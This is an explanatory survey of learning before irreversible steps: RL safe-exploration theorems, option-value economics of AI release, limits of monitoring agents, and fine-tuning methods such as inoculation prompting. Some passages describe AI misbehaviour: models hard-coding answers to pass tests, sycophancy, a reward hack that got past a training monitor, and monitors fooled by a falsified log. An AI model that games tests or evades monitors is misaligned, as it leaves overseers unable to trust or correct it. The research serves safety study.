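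By the theorem, such an agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, with probability 1. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its ordinary capability. They assume that the real environment never offers a permanent supply of near-maximum rewards, since an agent receiving them could reasonably stop exploring. Existing agents of this kind face the problem even without that assumption.

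Cohen and his co-authors illustrate the alternative with a Bayesian agent, which weighs the possibilities by their probability. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing at first but may start paying 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially gives a 50% chance that it never will. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then not worth the lost reward, so the agent stops trying, even though the action may later start paying 1. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height, and was wise not to test it.

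The theorem is of limited use to someone deciding whether to take a risky step, because it concerns systems that would succeed in every environment a computer could simulate. No developer needs such a system, and the theorem doesn't specify how soon destruction comes. It does show that a step can't be justified just because it might turn out to be much better, since the same is true of any step. The developer needs a reason to think that the benefit is likely enough, or a way to learn about it without taking the step.

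### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it by asking someone who already knows. Cohen and his co-authors built an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it hands control to a mentor and observes. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero.

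In the experiments, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. On average, it earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the proof covers only the safety of exploration, so Mentee could still enter a trap by taking an action that it wrongly predicted would be good.

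Plaut and his co-authors address that gap. In a 2024 paper, they measure success by the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's. They first show that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the situations into many small groups, where knowing the safe action for one group gives no clue about the others. An agent that asks too seldom has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

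The negative result holds even under an assumption called local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation:

$$|\mu^m(x)-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\leq L\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The left side is the safety lost in situation $x$ by copying what the mentor did in situation $x'$. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant $L$.

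The positive result keeps this assumption and also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn when no mistake is fatal. The agent mostly follows its current guess about what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret and the rate of asking go to zero as the run gets longer.

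How long it must be depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with a one-dimensional problem and a million steps might ask on 10% of them. With ten dimensions it might ask on 72%, and the bound on its rate of asking wouldn't fall to 10% until it had taken $10^{42}$ steps. These are worst-case figures, and real problems often have more structure than the theorem uses, but these figures make it hard to use the theorem as evidence that an agent in a complicated setting will need little supervision.

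Avoiding catastrophe is not enough if the agent also has to do something useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever. The agent can't safely find out which is which on its own, but it can ask a mentor who knows. Over a long run, the paper's algorithm earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, while asking less and less often. It works in environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. The paper compares the agent with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts against it, whereas an agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as possible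 from there.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent can either follow a baseline policy or abstain and do nothing. The algorithm learns from a situation only when it can guarantee that a mistake there won't be catastrophic, which in practice means the situation isn't too unfamiliar. Abstaining can preserve the option to act later, but it only helps if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a chatbot that declines to answer but not for a car that stops in the fast lane.

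The mentor also has to be good. Plaut et al. suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that application at all. If people reliably recognise dangerous actions, they can let the agent act and block the dangerous ones, which interferes with it less than having a mentor act in its place. Cohen et al. prefer to have the mentor act, because a person might never carry out some long and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. This seems a real concern for engineers who approve an AI agent's commands one at a time.

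### Experiments with simulated robots

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) report a run with no violations in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*. They trained a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, whose equations of motion were linear and fully known. Before each action, a second program predicted the drone's motion several steps ahead and altered the action if it carried more than a small probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving the safe region. The program also checked that the drone could reach a smaller region where it could stay safe indefinitely.

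In theory, this method allows an average of up to $\varepsilon T$ unsafe states in $T$ training steps. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, that would be 1,000 in a million steps. Pfrommer and his co-authors avoided these by shrinking the region that the second program treated as safe, which left a margin for recovering from a bad action. The drone then completed a million training steps with no violations. If the steps were independent, this would put the violation rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence, but the evidence is weaker because successive moments of a flight are far from independent.

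Bharadhwaj and his co-authors gave their agents much less information. In five simulated tasks that involved walking, navigating or handling objects, the agent was told only whether it had failed. It trained a safety critic, a network designed to overestimate the chance of failure, and drew another action whenever the critic rated one too risky. If it found no acceptable action after 100 attempts, it took the least risky one. Catastrophic failures still occurred during training, but at a rate up to 50% lower than with earlier methods.

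These results probably differ more because of what the agents knew beforehand than because of the quality of the algorithms. The drone's designers gave it exact equations and a safe region to retreat to. A developer who wants to cite the record of no violations in support of another system should first check whether that system has the equivalent of both.

In many of these experiments, the harm is not permanent. Thomas and colleagues trained four kinds of simulated robot and counted a fall, or in one task a head touching the ground, as a violation. Each violation ended the episode, and a new one began. That is a sensible way to count crashes, but the agent can learn from hundreds of them, which nobody could do with a real catastrophe. Cohen's grid with permanent traps models irreversibility better, though it is tiny.

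### From small worlds to language models

Small worlds are good for testing general claims. If no algorithm can safely choose between two unknown actions in "Heaven or Hell", a language model can't either unless it has extra information. It often does, because it has read about many dangers it has never encountered. It is therefore better placed than an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a developer can't treat this general knowledge as a policy known to be safe.

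Failure rates don't carry over from one kind of system to another. Knowing that a robot falls half as often under a new algorithm doesn't help us predict how often a language model with access to a company's servers will delete the wrong database. The theorems depend on assumptions that are hard to check for such a model. The bound of Xiong and colleagues counts states, but a model working with text may never see exactly the same state twice. Thomas and colleagues let the engineer specify which states are unsafe, but nobody has a complete list of the harmful things a model could do with a computer. Local generalisation is also doubtful if similarity is measured by wording, since one stray space in a delete command can change its target from a single folder to a whole disk. Plaut and his co-authors assume only that there is some way of describing situations such that those with similar descriptions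 are similarly safe. Such a description may exist, but their bounds worsen rapidly as the number of dimensions grows, and the internal descriptions that language models use have thousands of dimensions.

Training in isolation solves only part of the problem. Plaut and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once people use it. Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview fits that argument.

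An agent that works with real tools would benefit from recognising irreversible actions before taking them. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network to give each state a number that tends to rise over time. If vases often break and never mend, states with more broken vases get higher numbers. The designer can then reduce the agent's reward whenever an action raises the number. These numbers depend on the behaviour used for training. From recordings of someone repairing pottery, the network would learn that broken pots come before intact ones. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use random actions, but these explore a complex environment poorly. For example, random typing on a server would reveal very little about which commands can't be undone.

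*CASEL* (2026) applies some of these ideas to AI agents that use software tools. The system gives each proposed action a risk score and carries it out directly if the score is below a threshold. For riskier actions, it can choose an intervention, such as an additional check, if the expected reduction in harm outweighs the intervention's downsides. An intervention's effectiveness may depend on the tool and on whether the action is reversible, but the paper's simulator treats it as constant for each type of intervention, so it can't test this.

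The developer chooses the threshold by trying it on $n$ actions whose outcomes are known. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the chance that the bound fails, the true rate of harm among directly executed actions is no more than the observed rate plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If 1,000 such actions cause no harm, this bound still allows a harm rate of up to 3.9% at 95% confidence. A sharper formula for tests with no harm lowers that limit to 0.3%. With that formula, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless test actions to lower the limit to one in 100,000, all drawn from the same kind of work that the agent will do later.

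## Economic models: learning before a step that cannot be taken back

A developer who would need hundreds of thousands of harmless test actions to trust a system will often have to decide before that evidence exists. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, starting with whether to develop wild land. They ask how much it is worth to keep a choice open until better information arrives.

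Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the argument. In each of two periods, a planner decides whether to develop a piece of land, and development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits for the first period, but those for the second depend on an unknown fact $\theta$. Let $B(1,\theta)$ be the second-period benefit of developed land and $B(0,\theta)$ that of wild land. A planner who has left the land wild and then learns $\theta$ can pick the better of the two. A planner who never learns $\theta$ has to pick one and hope. The difference is the option value:

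$$OV=E[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}]-\max\{E[B(0,\theta)],E[B(1,\theta)]\}.$$

The value of being able to learn first can't be negative, because choosing after seeing the facts is never worse than choosing before. The result also holds for a planner who isn't averse to risk. The OECD gives three conditions for this value to matter: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

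### A release that nobody can recall

Suppose a company can release an AI system in a form that nobody can withdraw. The company earns 10 now, and later either gains another 50 with probability 0.6 or loses 60 with probability 0.4. The expected value is $10+0.6\times50-0.4\times60=16$, so releasing looks worthwhile.

The company could instead wait for one period and give up the 10. If it learns the truth in the meantime, it releases only in the good case, and waiting is worth $0.6\times50=30$. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth 6, because the company faces the same gamble without the initial 10. The option value is the difference, 24. The company could also run a reversible pilot that earns 1, costs 3 and reveals the truth. The pilot is worth $1-3+30=28$.

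| Choice | Value if waiting reveals the truth | Value if waiting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 16 | 16 |
| Wait | 30 | 6 |
| Pilot, then decide | 28 | 28 |

Immediate release is never the best choice here. If the company will learn the truth even without running the system, it should wait, because the pilot loses a net 2 and provides no extra information. If the company can learn the truth only by running the system, the pilot beats immediate release by 12 and waiting by 22. The case for an exploratory risk therefore depends on whether acting is the only way to get the knowledge.

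Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. If waiting reveals the truth with probability $q$, it is worth $6+24q$, and the pilot is better unless $q$ is above about 92%. If the pilot also reveals the truth only with probability $q$, it is worth $4+24q$, so releasing at once is better when $q$ is below 50%.

The company should pay at most 14 for a reliable forecast, even though the option value is 24. Without the forecast it would release and get 16, and with the forecast it would wait and get 30. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve, which is 24 here, from the net value of preserving, which is 14. People often confuse the two.

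The pilot's value also depends on whether it is reversible, and a small flaw in reversibility that hardly matters at moderate stakes can make the pilot not worth running when the stakes are high. Suppose the possible loss is 600 instead of 60. Immediate release is now worth −200, but a reversible pilot is still worth 28, because the company never releases the bad system. Now add a 5% chance that somebody copies the system during the pilot, which would expose the company to the full risk of release, worth $0.6\times50-0.4\times600=-210$. The pilot's value drops to 16. If the chance of copying is above about 12%, the company should do nothing.

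Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns doesn't depend on developing the land, and they call this "a very important assumption". Their example is a perennial wild relative of maize, found in the mountains of Mexico by a deliberate search, that breeders might use to make maize cheaper to grow. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option value was still about $0.33 billion, so the planner should develop only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. The knowledge comes from research on the plant, and ploughing up its habitat would destroy the chance of getting it. AI is a harder case because some knowledge about a system may come only from using it.

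### When expected information makes people less cautious

Fisher and Hanemann prove their result for a choice between full development and none. When the choice is how much to develop, *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition under which the prospect of information favours developing less now, but without such a condition it can favour developing more.

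For example, suppose a developer knows that one of two equally likely faults will matter next year. It can build a general safeguard against both now for 8, or wait and make repairs next year for 5 per fault. If it won't learn which fault matters by then, it would need both repairs, which cost 10, so it should build the safeguard now. If it will learn, it should skip the safeguard and pay 5 later. Expecting that information therefore makes the developer less cautious today. This differs from the land example, where the cautious choice was also the flexible one, because the cost of a safeguard cannot be recovered.

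Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause damage later. They found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if a person's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For a utility function $u$ of consumption, absolute risk aversion is $-u''/u'$ and prudence is $-u'''/u''$. With the common form $u(c)=c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, these are $\gamma/c$ and $(\gamma+1)/c$, so the condition holds only when $\gamma$ is below 1. People with a higher $\gamma$ are more averse to risk, and for them the prospect of better science is no reason to start prevention earlier.

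The exceptions may be less common than Epstein's paper suggested. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the usual result holds more widely than economists had recognised, in particular when information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. A developer who cites option value as a reason to delay should therefore check that delay preserves flexibility, which it may not do if, for example, it postpones work on safeguards.

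### Gradual adoption when time alone teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, a sector already using the new technology may be unable to switch back. With each year that passes without a disaster, the planner considers a future one less likely.

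Let $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ be the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and let $r$ be the discount rate. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is what the sector gains each year by switching. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is how fast it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the sector's total loss from being stuck, where $\delta$ is the damage relative to what the sector produces.

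In their example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The rule then gives these results as long as no disaster has happened:

| Year | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Sectors adopting, new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting, new technology grows 3.8% a year |
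|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly for most of this period, for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a disaster does more harm the faster the technology has improved. Second, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, postponing them loses very little value. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

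How slowly sectors should adopt the technology depends heavily on how the planner learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. At the lower growth rate, no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster still falls from 20% to 9% during that time. The assumption may be reasonable for misuses that researchers can discover without wide adoption, which is how Acemoglu and Lensman defend it. They also acknowledge that early use could help people learn, and that this might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

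In these models, companies are unlikely to follow the best path on their own. A company that bears only part of the damage adopts the technology too early, and the sectors most dangerous to society may adopt it first if their companies have little to lose. Barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting it for a fixed time can be better than no regulation.

### When only use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. In a two-period model, the probability of discovering in the first period that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", in which tests can reveal the harm without any adoption.

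Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3 per period, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt if the chance of harm is below a third. The table shows the best first-period adoption for an optimist, who puts the chance at 30%, and a pessimist, who puts it at 35%. The laboratory in the table detects half of all harmful technologies.

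| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Optimist adopts | Pessimist adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By doing | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | No | 59% | 46% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is reversible and using the technology is the only way to learn whether it is harmful, even the pessimistic planner should adopt it everywhere. The planner expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, but then knows whether the technology is harmful and expects to gain 0.585 in the second. On these figures, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm.

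If adoption is permanent, partial adoption is best. Let $x$ be the share that adopts, $b$ the benefit, $d$ the damage, $\mu$ the chance of harm and $w$ the weight on the second period. Learning adds $w\mu(d-b)x(1-x)$ to the expected value. The planner discovers a harmful technology with probability $x$, and the discovery protects only the $1-x$ that hasn't adopted it yet. Adopting nowhere teaches nothing, and adopting everywhere leaves nobody to protect. The best share is

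$$x=\frac12+\frac{b-\mu d}{2w\mu(d-b)}.$$

For the pessimist, any adoption is a gamble that a planner who couldn't learn would refuse. The gamble stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds about 37%.

When adoption is permanent, the optimist's best choice falls from 59% to zero if a laboratory can find half of the harms. Much of Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends on how people discover an AI system's effects in practice. Gans suggests that laboratory tests work for direct effects, such as those of drugs and building materials, but can miss effects that arise when people change their behaviour. A test might show that an AI tutor makes cheating easy, but not how students will study once everybody has one.

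The AI cases described earlier give mixed evidence on whether developers need to put a model into use to learn about its risks. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss needed no public use, while the most worrying early signs from Mythos Preview came from internal use. The Mythos Preview case supports limited use under close observation but not wide release, since a small number of users inside one company was enough to reveal those signs.

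Gans also assumes that society survives the first period still able to choose. That fits the harms Gans mainly discusses, such as job losses, misinformation and attacks on computer systems. But if a harm destroyed most of what society would have protected in the second period, nobody would have a chance to use what was learned in the first.

### Small tests and pilots

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer can test a system on a limited group before deciding on full release. The chance that a test with $m$ users produces information is $(m/\kappa)^{\alpha}$, where $\kappa$ is the number of users that guarantees it and $\alpha$ is less than 1. If $\kappa$ is a million and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has a 10% chance of producing information. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the chance is 63%. The case for small pilots is strong when $\alpha$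 is low, because including the other 990,000 users adds much risk but little information. A small pilot would teach much less about a fault that appears only when millions of people use a system at once.

In the paper's model, testing is worthwhile when uncertainty is high and the developer can withdraw the system. Some harms don't fully show up in the short run, so a test reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Developers test too little because they are more optimistic than the rest of society and don't bear all the harm. A tax on expected harm doesn't fully solve this, because the regulator can't see what a developer believes. The paper recommends that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a limited test, then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

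Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, looks at the same choice from a customer's side. A firm can deploy today's AI fully, run a pilot, or wait. Deployment earns money at once but requires a large expense that the firm can't recover, and a rigid system captures only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing but builds skills that the firm can use with whatever model comes next. Tewari gives the following values for an illustrative firm, where today's AI has a quality of 1:

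| Expected future quality of AI | Share of improvement a deployed system captures | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both piloting and waiting, since the firm can act on good news and ignore bad news. Faster expected progress can also make full deployment relatively less attractive, because it locks the firm into a rigid system that would miss most of that progress. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the reason for delay is instead growing damage. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, finds another reason: a firm that can use better AI only by giving it wider access to its data may rationally deploy less of it, because a break-in would then cost more.

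Tewari's pilot is worth running only if the skills it builds raise the value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. An impressive demonstration fails that test if it teaches the firm nothing it can reuse. Tewari also wants the firm to specify what result would lead it to deploy and what would make it give up. Both requirements would be just as useful for a developer's exploratory step.

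But the model assumes that the firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. This assumption fits poorly with tests for unknown dangers, which are worth running because nobody knows what they will find. The model also includes only the firm's own costs. In the first row of the table, the pilot is worth 0.103 more to the firm than waiting. If the pilot's expected harm to other people is more than 0.103, society would be better off if the firm waited, but the firm would still run the pilot.

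### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

The discussion so far has treated delay as safe apart from the benefits it gives up. Some people argue that delay is dangerous because it can prolong a period in which a technology is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and protection against it is still poor. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model has an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe rises as society grows richer, then falls once enough research goes into protection. If a society must go through the period of high risk anyway, it may be safer to go through it quickly.

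Let $h(A)$ be the yearly risk at technology level $A$, and $v(A)$ the speed at which technology advances through that level. The chance of a catastrophe during the crossing is

$$1-\exp\left(-\int\frac{h(A)}{v(A)}\,dA\right).$$

Doubling the speed everywhere halves the integral, as long as $h$ stays the same. Suppose the dangerous range normally takes 20 years to cross, at a risk of 1% a year.

| Pace | Years of danger | Yearly risk | Total risk |
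|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Twice as fast, same yearly risk | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk doubles | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk quadruples | 10 | 4% | 34% |

The argument is stronger if the present is dangerous too. A constant risk of 0.2% a year adds up to 18% over a century, as much as the risk of the slow crossing. If the new technology would end that constant risk, refusing to cross isn't the safe choice in the long run.

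Whether speed helps depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Moving faster leaves less time for testing, and the benefit disappears once the yearly risk rises in proportion to the speed. Some risks don't depend on time. If the danger comes from switching on each new generation of a system for the first time, and each of 20 generations carries a 1% risk, the total risk is about 18% whether they arrive over ten years or forty.

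Faster development can increase total risk if protection improves over time rather than as the technology advances. Suppose a new generation of AI carries a 2% risk today, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Ten generations released a year apart carry a total risk of about 12%, compared with about 9% if they are released two years apart. Protective research might also speed up as AI improves, which would reduce the benefit of slowing down.

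The case for moving faster through a period of high risk also depends on risk falling afterwards. In Aschenbrenner's model, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, risk falls because society moves resources into protection at the right time. Their own model gives a reason to doubt that this will happen without regulation, since companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. If no safer period follows, going faster only brings the next danger forward. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that Aschenbrenner's model has no learning about risks over time, so it leaves out the option value that moving more slowly would preserve.

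The argument is about how fast a whole society's technology advances, so a single developer can't easily use it to justify its own decisions. A company that releases a riskier system early adds to the danger now, but it shortens the dangerous period only if the release makes some protection arrive sooner. To rely on the argument, the company would need to name that protection and explain why the release would speed it up.

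### Harm completed in an instant

Developers often answer worries about a risky step by promising to watch it closely and stop it if anything goes wrong. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) work out when this can succeed for AI agents that take actions such as placing trades or sending payments. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system.

Some harms build up gradually, as when a trading agent's position creeps towards its limit. Monitoring can prevent these if the time needed to detect the problem and react is shorter than the time the harm takes to develop. The average detection time is

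$$\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{\Delta\ln(1/a)}{D},$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between checks, $a$ is the tolerated level of false alarms, and $D$ measures how clearly each check separates good behaviour from bad. With checks every ten minutes, $a$ at 1% and $D$ at 2, detection takes about 28 minutes. Checking twice as often halves that.

Other harms are complete the moment they begin, such as a sent payment or a trade that has gone through. If such events arrive at a constant rate $\Lambda$, the chance of at least one during a period $T$ is

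$$1-e^{-\Lambda T},$$

however many monitors there are and however fast they work. To lower this chance, the operator has to change what the agent can do, for example by taking away its access to payments. Halving a rate of 0.1% a week brings the risk over 200 weeks down from 18% to 9.5%.

A built-in delay also means the agent can't do harm instantly. If every payment becomes final only after an hour, a monitor that takes 28 minutes to detect a problem and five to react will usually have time to cancel the payment, but a 20-minute delay would usually be too short. Nagaraj and Lee count settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commitments as prevention, because the operator must build them in beforehand.

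Nagaraj and Lee state that their result assumes nothing the monitoring system does while the agent is running can change how often the instant harm arrives. In practice, an agent may behave strangely for hours before it makes a disastrous payment, and an operator who noticed could shut it down in time. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a shutdown helps only if it comes before the payment, and that the operator learns of the payment only when it happens. Their reply is convincing for harms that give no warning, but monitoring can help more than their formula allows when there is a warning. The result is therefore best read as a limit on what monitoring can do about sudden harms.

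A delay also helps only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends, and extra monitors may add little if they share a weakness. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the error variance by 40% compared with using one, and averaging a hundred reduces it by just under 50%. If they all read the same activity log, an attacker who falsifies the log can mislead all of them.

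In the release example with a possible loss of 600, a 5% chance that somebody would copy the system during the pilot reduced the pilot's value from 28 to 16. If copying takes no time and gives no warning, extra monitoring would not raise that value. A delay on outgoing data that let the company stop four out of five attempts would cut the chance of a successful copy to 1% and raise the value to 25.6, so the delay would be worth building if it cost less than 9.6.

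## Experiments on fine-tuning: making a model worse on purpose

Every calculation so far has used a guessed probability that a detour works. Fine-tuning experiments provide some measurements, because researchers can train the same small model many times, with and without the detour, and compare the results.

Some researchers make a model worse as a step towards improving it, while others, like OpenAI with gpt-oss, only want a bad copy to study. Researchers who plan to keep the model have the harder job, because they need to know that the bad behaviour is gone and hasn't just stopped showing up in tests.

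### Inoculation prompting

Models often learn a useful skill and a bad habit from the same training data. For example, a set of programming solutions may be written in good Python but hard-coded to return the one answer that the visible test expects. Inoculation prompting leaves these solutions unchanged and adds an instruction to every training prompt, in this case a request for code that passes only the visible test. People then use the finished model without that instruction.

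Two groups had the idea independently and published it in October 2025 under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the finished model answered other questions in English but still often in capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's behaviour elsewhere less. The effect depends on what the instruction says, since for code with security flaws, an instruction that mentioned the flaws worked but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed.

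In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) checked whether the useful skill survives. They trained Qwen 2, a small open model, on programming solutions that all cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow a request. The method also reduced flattery in maths answers, rudeness in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

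Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction brought out correlated with its later protection at between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow the instructions at all, so this test couldn't be used to choose between them. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. On the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

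Inoculation requires the developer to know about the bad habit beforehand, and longer training may weaken the protection. It also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked. One of the two became more likely to comply with harmful requests in general.

Later work has found further limits. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's mistaken sum. A model can lose its sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, without learning to give the right answer. However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no measurable interference when researchers combined the method with pretraining data chosen to encourage good behaviour.

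Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples carries hardly any risk during training, since the model only learns to predict answers that somebody else has written. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the model acts during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A model with real tools may then cheat under an instruction that permits it, which is how one reward hack got past Anthropic's training monitor. But for most of these experiments, the main danger comes afterwards, if the model that the developer keeps still has the bad behaviour.

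### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the bad trait to the model's internal workings instead of its instructions. Chen and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 work on "persona vectors", and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, explain how it works. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", researchers collect evil answers and good ones, run the model on both sets, and subtract one average from the other:

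$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{anti-trait}} .$$

During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the model's activations at one or more layers, so that $h$ becomes $h+\epsilon v$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. After training, they stop adding it.

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't need to learn evil from the data if the vector already supplies it, but Grant and colleagues also found a second effect. Ordinary training on evil answers moved the model further along the evil direction. When the vector was added, training moved it in the opposite direction, and this shift remained after the vector was removed.

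The researchers tested this by controlling the training signal directly. Without a defence, a model trained on evil answers scored 76 out of 100 for evil. Forcing the signal to push against the evil direction lowered the score to 9, and forcing it the other way raised it to 94. Removing the signal along that direction left the score at 78, so the protection seems to come from reversing the signal. The experiment tested the explanation but did not provide a usable method, because the models in these runs eventually became incoherent.

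Inoculation prompts only brought the signal along the evil direction close to zero, so they must work at least partly in some other way. In models that already had the trait, steering reduced it but inoculation didn't, although Grant and colleagues note that inoculation has reduced it in other experiments.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tried the method on a more ordinary problem. Teaching a model new facts can make it more likely to invent facts. They trained a model on 1,000 events from after its original training, which raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93%. Preventative steering brought invented answers back down to their earlier level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model away from invention had the same effect on invented answers, but accuracy fell to 37%. In this case, accepting the trait during training preserved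 much more accuracy on the new facts than suppressing it afterwards.

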